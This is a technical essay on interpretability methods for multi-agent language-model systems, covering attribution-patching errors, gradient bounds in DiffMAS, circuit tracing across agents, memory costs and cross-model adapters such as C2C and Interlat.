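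### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates how replacing an activation would change the output score by assuming that the slope at the original activation stays constant over the whole change. If M is the output score and the replacement changes the activation from a to a + δ, the estimated effect is ∇M(a)·δ. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations it covers.

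Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of this estimate into two parts:

error = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. If M is smooth enough along the path from a to a + δ, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ. In the receiver that computes y = m², the gradient estimate for replacing a message of 2 with 0 is 4 × (−2) = −8, while the true effect is −4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which makes the estimate exact.

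Earlier fixes for gradient scores corrected for curvature in the patched component itself, such as the curve of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the layers after that component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local value, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the local value produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

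They compute the right term by differentiating the gradient a second time in the direction δ, so the software never writes out H. This adds one backward pass for each component they correct. When the replacement is large, they divide it into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is the task of completing factual sentences.

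| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

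On the names task, the five-step correction removed most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the replacement was too large for a single curvature to describe. More steps reduced the error, but only to slightly below its uncorrected value. Integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step correction, but computing them for each head of the larger models would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

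Attribution patching did much worse on facts. Its estimates were off by more than half the range of true effects, and the corrections barely helped. The altered input may partly explain this. On the names task, the researchers swapped one name for another, while on facts they replaced a word with a random one from the vocabulary. An explanation of the lease would use a small, sensible edit, so its errors might be closer to those on the names task. But the answerer also has to recall a fact, and nobody has measured whether that matters more than the kind of edit.

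Correcting every component would give up much of the speed, so Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first estimate. A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components and caught 89 per cent of those with errors above 50 per cent, though only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such errors. In GPT-2 on names, correcting only the components above 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting them all, with 28 per cent of the computation. But computing the score for every component also adds computation, because it uses the same second derivative as the correction.

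One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. The method flagged the head, which had a reliability score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, a researcher who looked only at the top twenty would have missed it.

The correction can fail under saturation. At a = b = 1 in the example of the two readers, the slope and the second derivative are both 0, so the one-step estimate for removing both messages is also 0. A five-step estimate uses the slopes where the sum is 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each step lowers the sum by 0.4, so the estimate is −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. This estimate requires changing both messages together, but Zhang and Wang's guarantee covers replacing components one at a time.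 Replacing several at once adds a curvature term for each pair, and there would be far too many pairs to compute them all.

### What joining agents adds

No published experiment seems to have compared gradient scores with exact replacements across a latent link, so this section relies on mathematics and some cautious inference from single models.

The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the agents a signal passes through. If each of ten agents scales a small change by 0.8, the change shrinks to 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 times its original size. If each scales it by 1.2, it grows to 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19 times its original size. These effects are known as vanishing and exploding gradients in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. A Jacobian can also shrink a change in one direction and enlarge it in another. If each agent scales one part of a message by 0.8 and another by 1.2, gradients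 that started equal differ by a factor of 58 after ten agents.

In a linear system, gradient scores measure influence correctly. If every agent multiplies its input by 0.8, the first agent has little influence on the result, and its small gradient reflects that. The scores can mislead when the slope at the actual message differs from the slopes at other possible messages.

Suppose each of ten agents passes on a yes or no, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and cleans up small errors as it does so. We can describe an agent like this by

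g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

If each agent in a chain of ten turns its input x into 3x² − 2x³, an input of 0 or 1 passes through unchanged, and anything in between moves towards the nearer of the two. The slope of this function, 6x − 6x², is 0 at both ends. When the first agent's message is 0 or 1, the derivative of the last agent's output with respect to that message is therefore 0, even though the message completely determines the output. Agents that correct errors reliably will tend to have slopes near 0 for the same reason, so a very small gradient between them might be a sign that communication works well.

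Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 give the correct score of 1 in theory, but the software averages the slope at a limited number of points. Almost all of the change through ten agents happens near x = 0.5, where the slope is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With ten points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the point at 0.5 dominates the average and the score comes out at 5.8. The method may therefore need hundreds of points for ten agents, even if ten points are enough for one agent.

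Attention creates a similar problem inside a single link. The gradient for an entry in the reader's cache is proportional to the weight the answerer gives it. Suppose the clause about the special case gets a weight of 0.01 because the case doesn't apply. In a lease where it does apply, the entry's key might fit the answerer's query much better, raising its raw attention score by 7. Extrapolating from the slope gives a weight of 0.08, but the actual weight would be 0.92. A gradient score would rate the clause as unimportant, even though a different version of it could determine the answer.

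Large gradients can mislead too. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. If the starting value is sin²θ, then after n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿθ), and its derivative with respect to θ is

2ⁿ·sin(2ⁿ⁺¹θ)

After ten steps, the derivative can be as large as 1,024, although the value itself stays between 0 and 1. The derivative's sign also reverses whenever θ changes by about 0.0015, so the derivative is exact but predicts the effect only of smaller changes. It is not yet known whether agents that revise one another's messages over many rounds behave like this. If they do, averaging the effect of many realistic replacements would be more informative than any single gradient.

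Curvature accumulates as well. If the sender computes s(x) and the receiver computes r(s), the second derivative of the result is

r″(s)·(s′(x))² + r′(s)·s″(x)

The receiver's curvature contributes to the error of attribution patching in proportion to the square of the sender's slope. After ten agents that each enlarge a change by a factor of 1.2, the slope is 6.19 and its square is about 38, so the error can grow faster than the estimate. Zhang and Wang decline to state a theorem for whole networks because of a related problem, which is that bounds on curvature can multiply with depth.

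Measurements in single models show different effects of depth. In GPT-2, the curvature changed much faster for heads in the first layer (median estimate 0.065) than in the last (0.0001). This would suggest larger errors for the reader, whose activations pass through all of the answerer's layers as well as its own. In Gemma-2-2B, though, the estimates didn't fall steadily with depth, so a longer path may make gradient scores less accurate but doesn't necessarily do so.

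### The bound in DiffMAS

DiffMAS seems to protect somewhat against fading gradients, because its agents add entries to a shared cache and never overwrite earlier ones. Yu and colleagues support this with Proposition 3.1, which compares two ways of connecting agents.

In the overwriting system, each agent replaces a state h of fixed size. The proposition assumes that every agent's Jacobian scales any change by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. It follows that

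‖∂L/∂hⱼ‖ ≤ ρᴷ⁻ʲ·‖∂L/∂hₖ‖

where hⱼ is the state after agent j, hₖ is the final state, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. In the appending system, Zⱼ is the part of the message that agent j wrote and Z is the whole message, with all the parts joined end to end. Here

‖∂L/∂Zⱼ‖ ≤ ‖∂L/∂Z‖

and no factor depends on the number of agents in between.

The second result is true of any vector, since a part can't be longer than the whole. It limits how large the gradient for an agent's part can be, but not how small. If the gradients for the planner's, critic's and refiner's parts have lengths 0, 0 and 3, the whole gradient has length 3 and the inequality holds for all three parts, although no signal reaches the planner or the critic. The main text's conclusion that all intermediate agents contribute "comparably accessible gradient signal" therefore doesn't follow. The same passage includes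 the caveat that the solver's attention weights may weaken the gradient further, and the appendix includes another, that overwriting systems need not shrink changes in the way the proposition assumes.

The inequality also covers only the direct route from an agent's entries to the solver. In DiffMAS, the critic reads the planner's entries before it writes its own. Suppose the error is L = z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ is the planner's entry and z₂ = 3z₁ is the critic's. The direct gradients are 1 and 2, so the vector they form has length √5, or about 2.2. But a small change in z₁ also changes z₂, so L changes by 1 + 2·3 = 7 times the change in z₁. The gradient along the indirect route passes through the critic's Jacobian, so it can shrink or grow with the number of agents, as in an overwriting system.

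Yu and colleagues also point to their experiment with zeroed latent steps. The system solved two fewer problems whether they zeroed the steps of the critic, the refiner, or the planner and critic together. They regard the equal losses as consistent with the proposition, because all the agents' entries remain equally accessible. But zeroing the planner and critic together did no more damage than zeroing the critic alone, which could equally mean that the two agents duplicate each other. The experiment also cannot show how large the gradients are.

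A researcher with the weights could measure this directly. For four agents with 72,000 places to patch, exact replacement at 200 of them would take under seven minutes at two seconds per run. Half could have high gradient scores, to catch false positives, and half could have scores near zero, where saturation and error correction would hide an influence. If the exact effects and the estimates disagree, the same measurements could help correct the remaining estimates. Zhang and Wang describe a companion method, Guided-AP, that learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few exact replacements in a single model.

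## Circuit tracing across agents

Patching and gradient scores can show that a number in the reader's message influenced the reply "thirty", but not what that number stands for. Circuit tracing is meant to find the meaning by using features that a person may be able to name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that many later papers use. They designed it for a single model.

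### A readable substitute for one model

Besides the attention step, each transformer layer has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's hidden state separately through thousands of simple units called neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it represents. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

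A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP with units that are easier to name. If h is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

z = f(Wᵢₙh + bᵢₙ)

y = Wₒᵤₜz + bₒᵤₜ

where f turns low values into zero and y should match the MLP's output. The list z has many more entries than h, but training penalizes nonzero entries, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Each entry is a feature.

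Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Their largest set for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, they trained 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. The average reconstruction error, the share of the MLPs' output that the features did not reproduce, was 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

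### From the substitute to a graph

The features alone are too inaccurate to explain an answer. When they replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. (The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident.) The researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt they want to explain.

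1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace each MLP with its features plus error nodes, which hold whatever the features missed on this prompt.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, meaning the weights that each token gives to earlier ones. They also freeze the divisors in normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state.
4. They compute the influence of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output.
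5. They prune the resulting attribution graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output.
6. They change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so the matching output is no evidence that the features are good. The survey also reports that removing the error nodes from a related kind of graph severely disrupted the model.

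Freezing makes the connections between features linear. If a feature has activation a, and each unit of a adds w to the input of a later feature, the edge between them has weight a·w. Suppose a "say thirty" feature gets 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 from a feature for the special case in the lease, 2 × 0.5 = 1 from a feature for notice periods, and −0.6 from an error node. These three edges add up to its whole input, 4.

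This is gradient times input, which gave the wrong answer for the curved function y = m². It is exact here because every connection in the corrected copy is linear. But the software makes them linear by blocking the gradient through the MLPs, the attention patterns and the normalization divisors, so the resulting gradients are not the derivatives of the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, notes that the edges leave out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

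Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and cuts the number of edges roughly 500-fold, but the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in the original model, it answered "Sacramento", as the graph predicted. This is good evidence that the Texas step is real.

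Some of these checks are less informative than they look because the researchers usually hold attention patterns fixed and also fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which makes a feature's direct effect on the next one almost certain to match the graph. Checking whether effects further along the path also match is a stronger test. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected copy, the results were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over the following layers.

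### What the graphs have explained so far

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failed case, they could not trace Haiku's refusal of a scrambled-letter request for malware back to its source, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

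Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how complete a graph is. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

Freezing attention patterns can also leave an important step unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not explain why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this by dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. One important feature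 represents names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed it from the "Sally" side of the attention score, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

To do this, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which decompose the hidden state instead of approximating the MLP. As a result, influences that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. Two alternatives, including a substitute for the attention layers, produced larger errors because mistakes accumulated from layer to layer.

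Outside replications and public tools have since spread the method to other models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* broadly confirms that the method can find interesting structure, but hints that different substitutes may divide the same mechanism differently. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes graphs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses published transcoders for Qwen3 models, with 163,840 features in each. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include readable parts for attention as well as MLPs. All these models are much less capable than the best current ones.

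### What a second agent adds

Suppose we want one graph that runs from the words of the lease, through the reader's features and its message, to the answerer's "thirty".

Each model needs its own transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training them takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a model with two billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with nine billion. Agents that run the same model, as in LatentMAS, could share a set. But researchers normally train transcoders on activations from ordinary text, not from latent steps, and Haiku's scrambled prompt suggests that features may capture little of such unfamiliar activity. The LoRA weights in DiffMAS also change the model that the transcoders have to imitate. Researchers would probably need to train the transcoders on the collective's own activations.

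We also need a number for each connection across the link. Let d be the direction in which one of the reader's features changes the reader's hidden state, e the direction that activates one of the answerer's features, and J the derivative of the path between them with the attention patterns frozen. The edge weight is

a·(eᵀJd)

where a is the activation of the reader's feature. The two features don't have to correspond in meaning, although finding ones that do would make graphs of unlike models easier to compare. If the reader passes its cache to a copy of the same model, J contains only frozen attention weights, frozen normalization divisors and fixed matrices. It is the same calculation as for two tokens inside one model.

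An adapter makes this harder. The one in RecursiveMAS computes h + W₂σ(W₁h), where only the h term is linear. Blocking the gradient through the nonlinear term, as circuit tracing does with an MLP, removes that term's contribution from the graph, but if we let the gradient through, the edge is reliable only for small changes. A transcoder trained on the adapter would solve this but add another error node. *See What I See, Know What I Think* lets different models exchange caches through a learned transformation of the sender's keys and values, which would need similar treatment.

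Two extensions of circuit tracing come close to this problem. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1, an image generator with separate streams for text and image, and trains transcoders for each stream. But both streams belong to one model and learned to work together from the start. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers Gemma-3-4b-it, a language model that also takes images. Its graphs begin at the token embeddings, so they seem to leave out the separate network that turns an image into those embeddings. An equivalent graph for the two agents would begin at the message and leave out the reader.

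### Attention to another agent's cache

When the message is a KV cache, the answerer can use it only through attention, so freezing the attention patterns leaves out much of the explanation. The graph might show that the answerer said "thirty" because it gave a large weight to the entry for "thirty" in the reader's cache. But the lease contains both "sixty" and "thirty", and the graph wouldn't show why the answerer picked "thirty", the special case.

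Kamath and colleagues' method could answer this by pairing features across the agents. Ignoring bias and error terms, the attention score is

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ·bⱼ·mᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the answerer's current token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at a token in the lease, and mᵢⱼ measures how well the two fit that attention head. Suppose the largest term pairs "looking for a notice period" with "number of days". We would then know that the answerer had searched for any number of days and had not checked whether the special case applied.

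With 200 active features on each side, one head would have 40,000 feature pairs for each token of the lease. The search also grows with the number of agents. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) points out that each agent in a relay appends its whole cache, so the message lengthens in proportion to the number of agents. Making attention sparser could help. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that a model trained this way needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of an edge, and the time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

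Even a full list of pairs doesn't completely explain an attention pattern. The weights sum to one, so an entry can get a high weight because the others have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores for the other tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. The answerer might have ignored the general clause because something in the reader's cache lowered the clause's score.

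### Many steps in one answer

An attribution graph usually explains one output token, so to explain a long answer, a researcher must choose which tokens to trace. In a rhyming couplet by the model Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced the final word, "rabbit", back to features that were active before the model started the line. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), when they added a feature for a different word, the line ended in that word in 70 per cent of 25 poems. A graph can therefore link a word to features active many words earlier. But it holds the words in between fixed, so explaining why the model chose them takes separate graphs.

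Longer reasoning causes problems for other attribution methods too. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the number of operations grows with the length of the answer multiplied by the length of the context, and that intermediate reasoning tokens receive most of the attribution, so little reaches the original input. A graph of agents that reason at length might trace "thirty" only as far as the answerer's previous sentence. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected reasoning tokens and combines the results into graphs for whole sentences. This reduces the computation but can leave out the step that caused the error.

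Latent steps avoid the break at each word, so a single attribution graph could in principle run through all of them. The graph would need features for each step, though, and nobody yet knows whether people could name those features clearly.

The differentiable link provides J, the derivative across the boundary, which researchers can use to calculate the weight of an edge between a feature in the reader and a feature in the answerer. They would still have to train the transcoders, explain the attention patterns, name the features and test the result.

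If the agents communicate in text, we could instead draw one graph that ends at the reader's word "thirty" and another that starts there. The answerer gets only that word from the reader, so the two graphs include everything that passed between the agents, and they join at a word anyone can read. But a long message would need a graph for each important word, and no single calculation would give the lease's influence on the answer.

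### How much of the influence would remain

Each agent's error nodes would interrupt some of the paths back to the lease. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that each substitute captures 80 per cent of the relevant influence and that the losses multiply. A trace through three agents would then retain

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or 51 per cent. If each substitute captured 61 per cent, the replacement score of the example graph, three agents would leave only 23 per cent.

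Real errors may not multiply like this. The answerer also has the tenant's question, whose influence doesn't pass through the reader. If half of the influence on the answerer comes from the question, a trace through the two agents retains 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72, compared with 0.64 if everything comes from the reader. The losses may also be correlated, since an unusual lease might produce large errors in both agents and a routine one few in either. We also can't tell from the total whether the mistake about the special case is in the 51 per cent that the trace retains or the 49 per cent that it loses.

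The error nodes prevent one kind of accumulation by restoring each agent's actual activations, so the answerer's substitute receives the true message even if the reader's features are poor. But this correction holds only for the original input. If we change a feature in the reader to test the graph, errors can grow through the reader's remaining layers and then through the answerer's. Predictions already deteriorate over the layers of one model, so they might become unreliable faster than the illustration suggests.

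### The graphs that exist

A limited search in October 2026 found no published attribution graph that connects features in one agent to features in another. Existing graphs of agent groups use units larger than features. GBC's edges connect whole texts. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns the written record of a failed run into a graph, which a language model navigates to find the critical error. The paper reports the best results so far on Who&When, a standard benchmark for this task. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with contributions from agents' actions and messages. Unlike circuit tracing, none of these methods needs access to a model's activations.

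Work on latent links has so far replaced caches without dividing them into features. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng and colleagues describe the mismatched cache as a counterpart of activation patching at the boundary between agents. Their experiments can show that the message mattered, but not which concepts it carried.

### The reply that it is one deeper network

An optimist can answer that the boundary between agents is not special, because agents joined by continuous links resemble one deeper network. With better transcoders and more computing power, a method that works through 36 layers should also work through 72.

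Some links make two agents work almost like a single model. *Agent Primitives* relies on the fact that a transformer generates text from its stored keys and values, whatever the original tokens were. If both agents run the same model and the reader sends its cache entries for the lease without taking any latent steps, the answerer does much the same computation as a single model that processes the lease followed by the question. The pair is more like one model with a longer input than a deeper model, so existing circuit tracing should apply with little change.

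Latent steps weaken the comparison. In DiffMAS, three agents can each take ten latent steps before the solver starts. At 36 layers per step, the longest path passes through more than a thousand layers. Shorter paths also exist, and nobody has measured which paths carry most of the influence. Adapters between different models weaken the comparison further, because the models did not learn to work together in their original training.

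Even where the comparison holds, circuit tracing would have the same problems on the deeper network as on a single model. The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts for Haiku, and joining two models is unlikely to raise that share.

Researchers could test the optimist's reply with Qwen3 models, for which both transcoders and LatentMAS results exist. They could give one model both the lease and the question, then split the two between a reader and an answerer, and compare the resulting graphs. They could then add latent steps one at a time and record how much of the influence comes from error nodes. The test should use ordinary leases rather than the random names from the cache audit, because the transcoders are unlikely to have features for invented words.

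## Large and dissimilar models in one graph

Qwen3 models suit that test because they are small and closely related. In other collectives, larger models and longer runs increase the memory needed to compute a gradient, and models from different developers represent the same lease in different ways.

### What a backward pass has to store

When a model only generates text, the software can discard most of a layer's working values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of those values again. For example, the derivative of y = m² is 2m, so the software must keep m to compute it. In a transformer, the software stores several lists of numbers for every token at every layer.

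For one run of one agent, let n be the number of tokens, d the width of the hidden states and L the number of layers. If the software stores c lists per token and layer, and each number takes b bytes, a whole collective needs roughly

memory ≈ c·b·Σ nᵢdᵢLᵢ

where the sum covers every run of every agent. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the number of terms. The later terms can also be larger, because each agent may have to process more messages.

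Yang and colleagues reduce the number of recorded tokens in GBC. An agent's fixed prompt comes first, so nothing in it depends on text from other agents. The software processes the prompt's k tokens without recording them, keeps their keys and values, and records only the other n − k tokens. This reduces memory growth from O(n d L) to O((n − k) d L).

Take a model with 64 layers and hidden states 5,120 numbers wide, a prompt of 3,000 tokens and another 1,000 tokens of messages and reply. At two bytes per number, one list per token and layer takes

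4,000 × 5,120 × 64 × 2 bytes = 2.6 GB

Storing fifteen such lists takes 39 GB. Recording only the last 1,000 tokens reduces this to 9.8 GB, plus a smaller amount for the prompt's keys and values.

This saving depends on the prompt coming before the message. In LatentMAS, the sender's cache comes first, and the receiver's prompt tokens attend to it, so their hidden states depend on it. The software then has to record all 4,000 tokens. Four agents working for three rounds would need 12 × 39 GB, or about 470 GB.

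They don't need it all at once, however. With checkpointing, the software can store only the messages, then work backwards through the agents, rerunning each one with recording on and passing the gradient of its message to the agent before it. Peak memory is then one agent's 39 GB plus the messages and the models' weights. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so with the rerun, scoring everything for one output takes about as much computation as running the collective three more times. A researcher who wants gradients for hundreds of internal features needs a separate backward pass for each.

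Computing time seems a more serious limit than memory. Yang and colleagues ran models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on four A40 GPUs, but they write that the repeated forward and backward passes limit the method's use on larger systems and longer interactions.

### How large the collectives are

The published differentiable collectives are small. LMNet joins fourteen copies of a half-billion-parameter model, and DiffMAS has four agents that share one model of up to 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues tested Interlat with pairs of models of up to eight billion parameters, but they tested three agents only with half-billion-parameter models. Adding the third agent raised the success rate on familiar household tasks from 61.2 per cent to at most 62.9 per cent. C2C joins two models at a time, each with up to 14 billion parameters.

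Du and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out much of what real collectives involve, such as larger teams, changing roles, long tasks and external tools. To see what a much larger group would require, suppose a thousand agents exchanged 50,000 messages.

If each message came from a run as large as the one in the memory example, recording all the runs would take about 2 million GB. Checkpointing would avoid that, but one machine would need about 17 days to repeat the runs at half a minute each. Either way, no gradient would pass between agents that exchanged text.

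### What differs between two models

To join dissimilar models, an engineer must first decide which of their parts correspond. Their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may divide the lease differently. If one treats "sixty" as a single token and another splits it into "six" and "ty", the fifth entry in one model's cache may not cover the same text as the fifth in the other's.

Width and depth don't always increase together. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) lists Llama-3.2-3B with 28 layers and hidden states 3,072 numbers wide, while the slightly larger Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and a width of 2,560. A matrix can convert one width to the other, but it doesn't show which layers of the two models do the same work.

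Models can also encode position differently. Many rotate pairs of numbers in a token's key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Suppose one model turns a pair by 0.001 radians per position and another by 0.0005. At position 1,000, the first has turned it by 1 radian and the second by 0.5. A converter has to undo the first rotation and apply the second, which no single fixed matrix can do at every position. If the tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens, the same piece of text can also have different position numbers in the two models.

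Even models with the same tokenizer, width, depth and position encoding can learn different features. Training starts from random weights, so the 700th number in one model's hidden state need not mean the same thing as the 700th number in another's.

### The adapter in C2C

C2C, introduced in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025), can connect models with different tokenizers and numbers of layers. To match tokens, it turns each of the receiver's tokens back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it uses the one that covers the most text. To match layers, it pairs the two models' last layers and works backward until the shallower model has no layers left. When a 36-layer model sends to a 28-layer one, the receiver's first layer is paired with the sender's ninth, and the sender's first eight layers have no partner.

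Both models process the same text, and a trained adapter called a fuser combines their caches at each pair of layers. With the gate written separately, the receiver's cache C becomes

C + g·F(C, S)

where S is the sender's cache. F joins the two caches, passes them through trained layers and adjusts the weight of each attention head according to the input. The gate g is either 0 or 1 in use, so each layer either takes the fuser's output or ignores it. Since g is fixed after training, it doesn't interrupt the gradient in the layers that are switched on.

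The receiver's own cache contributes much of the performance. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with the converted cache, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding the fuser's output to the receiver's cache instead raised accuracy to 44.9 per cent, and adding the gates raised it to 48.0 per cent.

C2C also kept about three-quarters of its gain over fine-tuning when the sender was a copy of the receiver. Fine-tuning the receiver alone gave an average of 41.5 per cent, C2C with a copy as the sender gave 46.4, and C2C with a different model gave 48.0. This fits the cache audit, which detected no benefit from giving C2C's receiver the right example.

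The fuser is itself a large model. Fu and colleagues trained 478 million parameters to connect a model of 0.5 billion parameters to one of 0.6 billion. A researcher who wants to trace the answer "thirty" back to the sender has to explain the fuser too. Suppose it multiplies a number s from the sender by a weight w that depends on the receiver's cache. The derivative with respect to s is w, so the score for the sender's number can change when only the receiver's cache has changed. A researcher who assumed that the fuser passes s along unchanged would wrongly look for the cause in the sender.

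Connecting every model to every other in this way takes one fuser for each sender-receiver pair, so N models need N(N − 1) fusers and ten models need ninety. Fu and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep the amount of training proportional to N. Kim and colleagues instead connect each model to a shared space with one encoder and one decoder. Ten models then need only twenty adapters, but this works only if the models can use the same space.

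### The adapter in Interlat

Interlat converts last-layer hidden states into vectors the receiver can process in place of word embeddings. Its adapter uses a self-attention layer to mix information between message positions, then a projection to rescale the result. Du and colleagues place the converted message between two marker tokens in the receiver's input.

Without the adapter, success on familiar household tasks fell from 70.5 to 4.1 per cent, although the receiver still wrote fluent text. The sender was an instruction-tuned version of the receiver's base model, so the two had the same width and depth. An adapter can therefore be necessary even between closely related models, as with LMNet's edge modules.

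The receiver also has to learn to use the messages. During training, Du and colleagues replaced varying portions of the message with the embeddings of a written plan. Without these replacements, success was only 33.1 per cent. They also rewarded the receiver for making different predictions when it got a message from another task. For about the first 2,000 training steps, its predictions hardly differed between the two messages, and then the difference grew quickly.

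This method also worked between different models. A Llama receiver trained on messages from Qwen succeeded on 71.0 per cent of the familiar tasks, compared with 70.7 per cent when the sender was another Llama. But training also changed the receiver's weights, so the conversion doesn't happen only in the adapter. The adapter's self-attention also makes tracing harder, because the fifth position of the converted message can contain information from the fortieth position of the sender's message. Anyone building an attribution graph would need to explain that attention pattern before the graph reached the receiver.

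### Evidence for shared features

A successful adapter shows that one model can use another's representations after conversion, but the two models need not have the same features. To test how closely models correspond, Kim and colleagues took nine candidates and fitted a linear map from each one's activations, halfway through its layers, to those of Llama-3.2-3B. They then measured how often the predicted activation identified the right text among 4,096. It did so 98.6 to 99.6 per cent of the time for four models, but no more than 4.7 per cent of the time for the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B.

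Kim and colleagues then built their shared space from Llama and three of the compatible models, and added the fourth, OLMo-2-7B, afterwards. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 features in this space, with 32 active at a time. When two models processed the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, or about 60 per cent of all the features active in either model. Almost none would overlap by chance. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, even though it wasn't used to train the dictionary.

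One of these features responded to number words such as "two" and "three" in Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo. A feature like this could help trace "sixty" and "thirty" between a reader and an answerer built on different models. But Kim and colleagues chose this example from features with high overlap, so it isn't typical.

Matching dictionaries after training works less well. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which matching paired only a minority of features. It also reports that most features differ between dictionaries whose training differs only in the random starting point. A failure to match two dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the underlying models differ.

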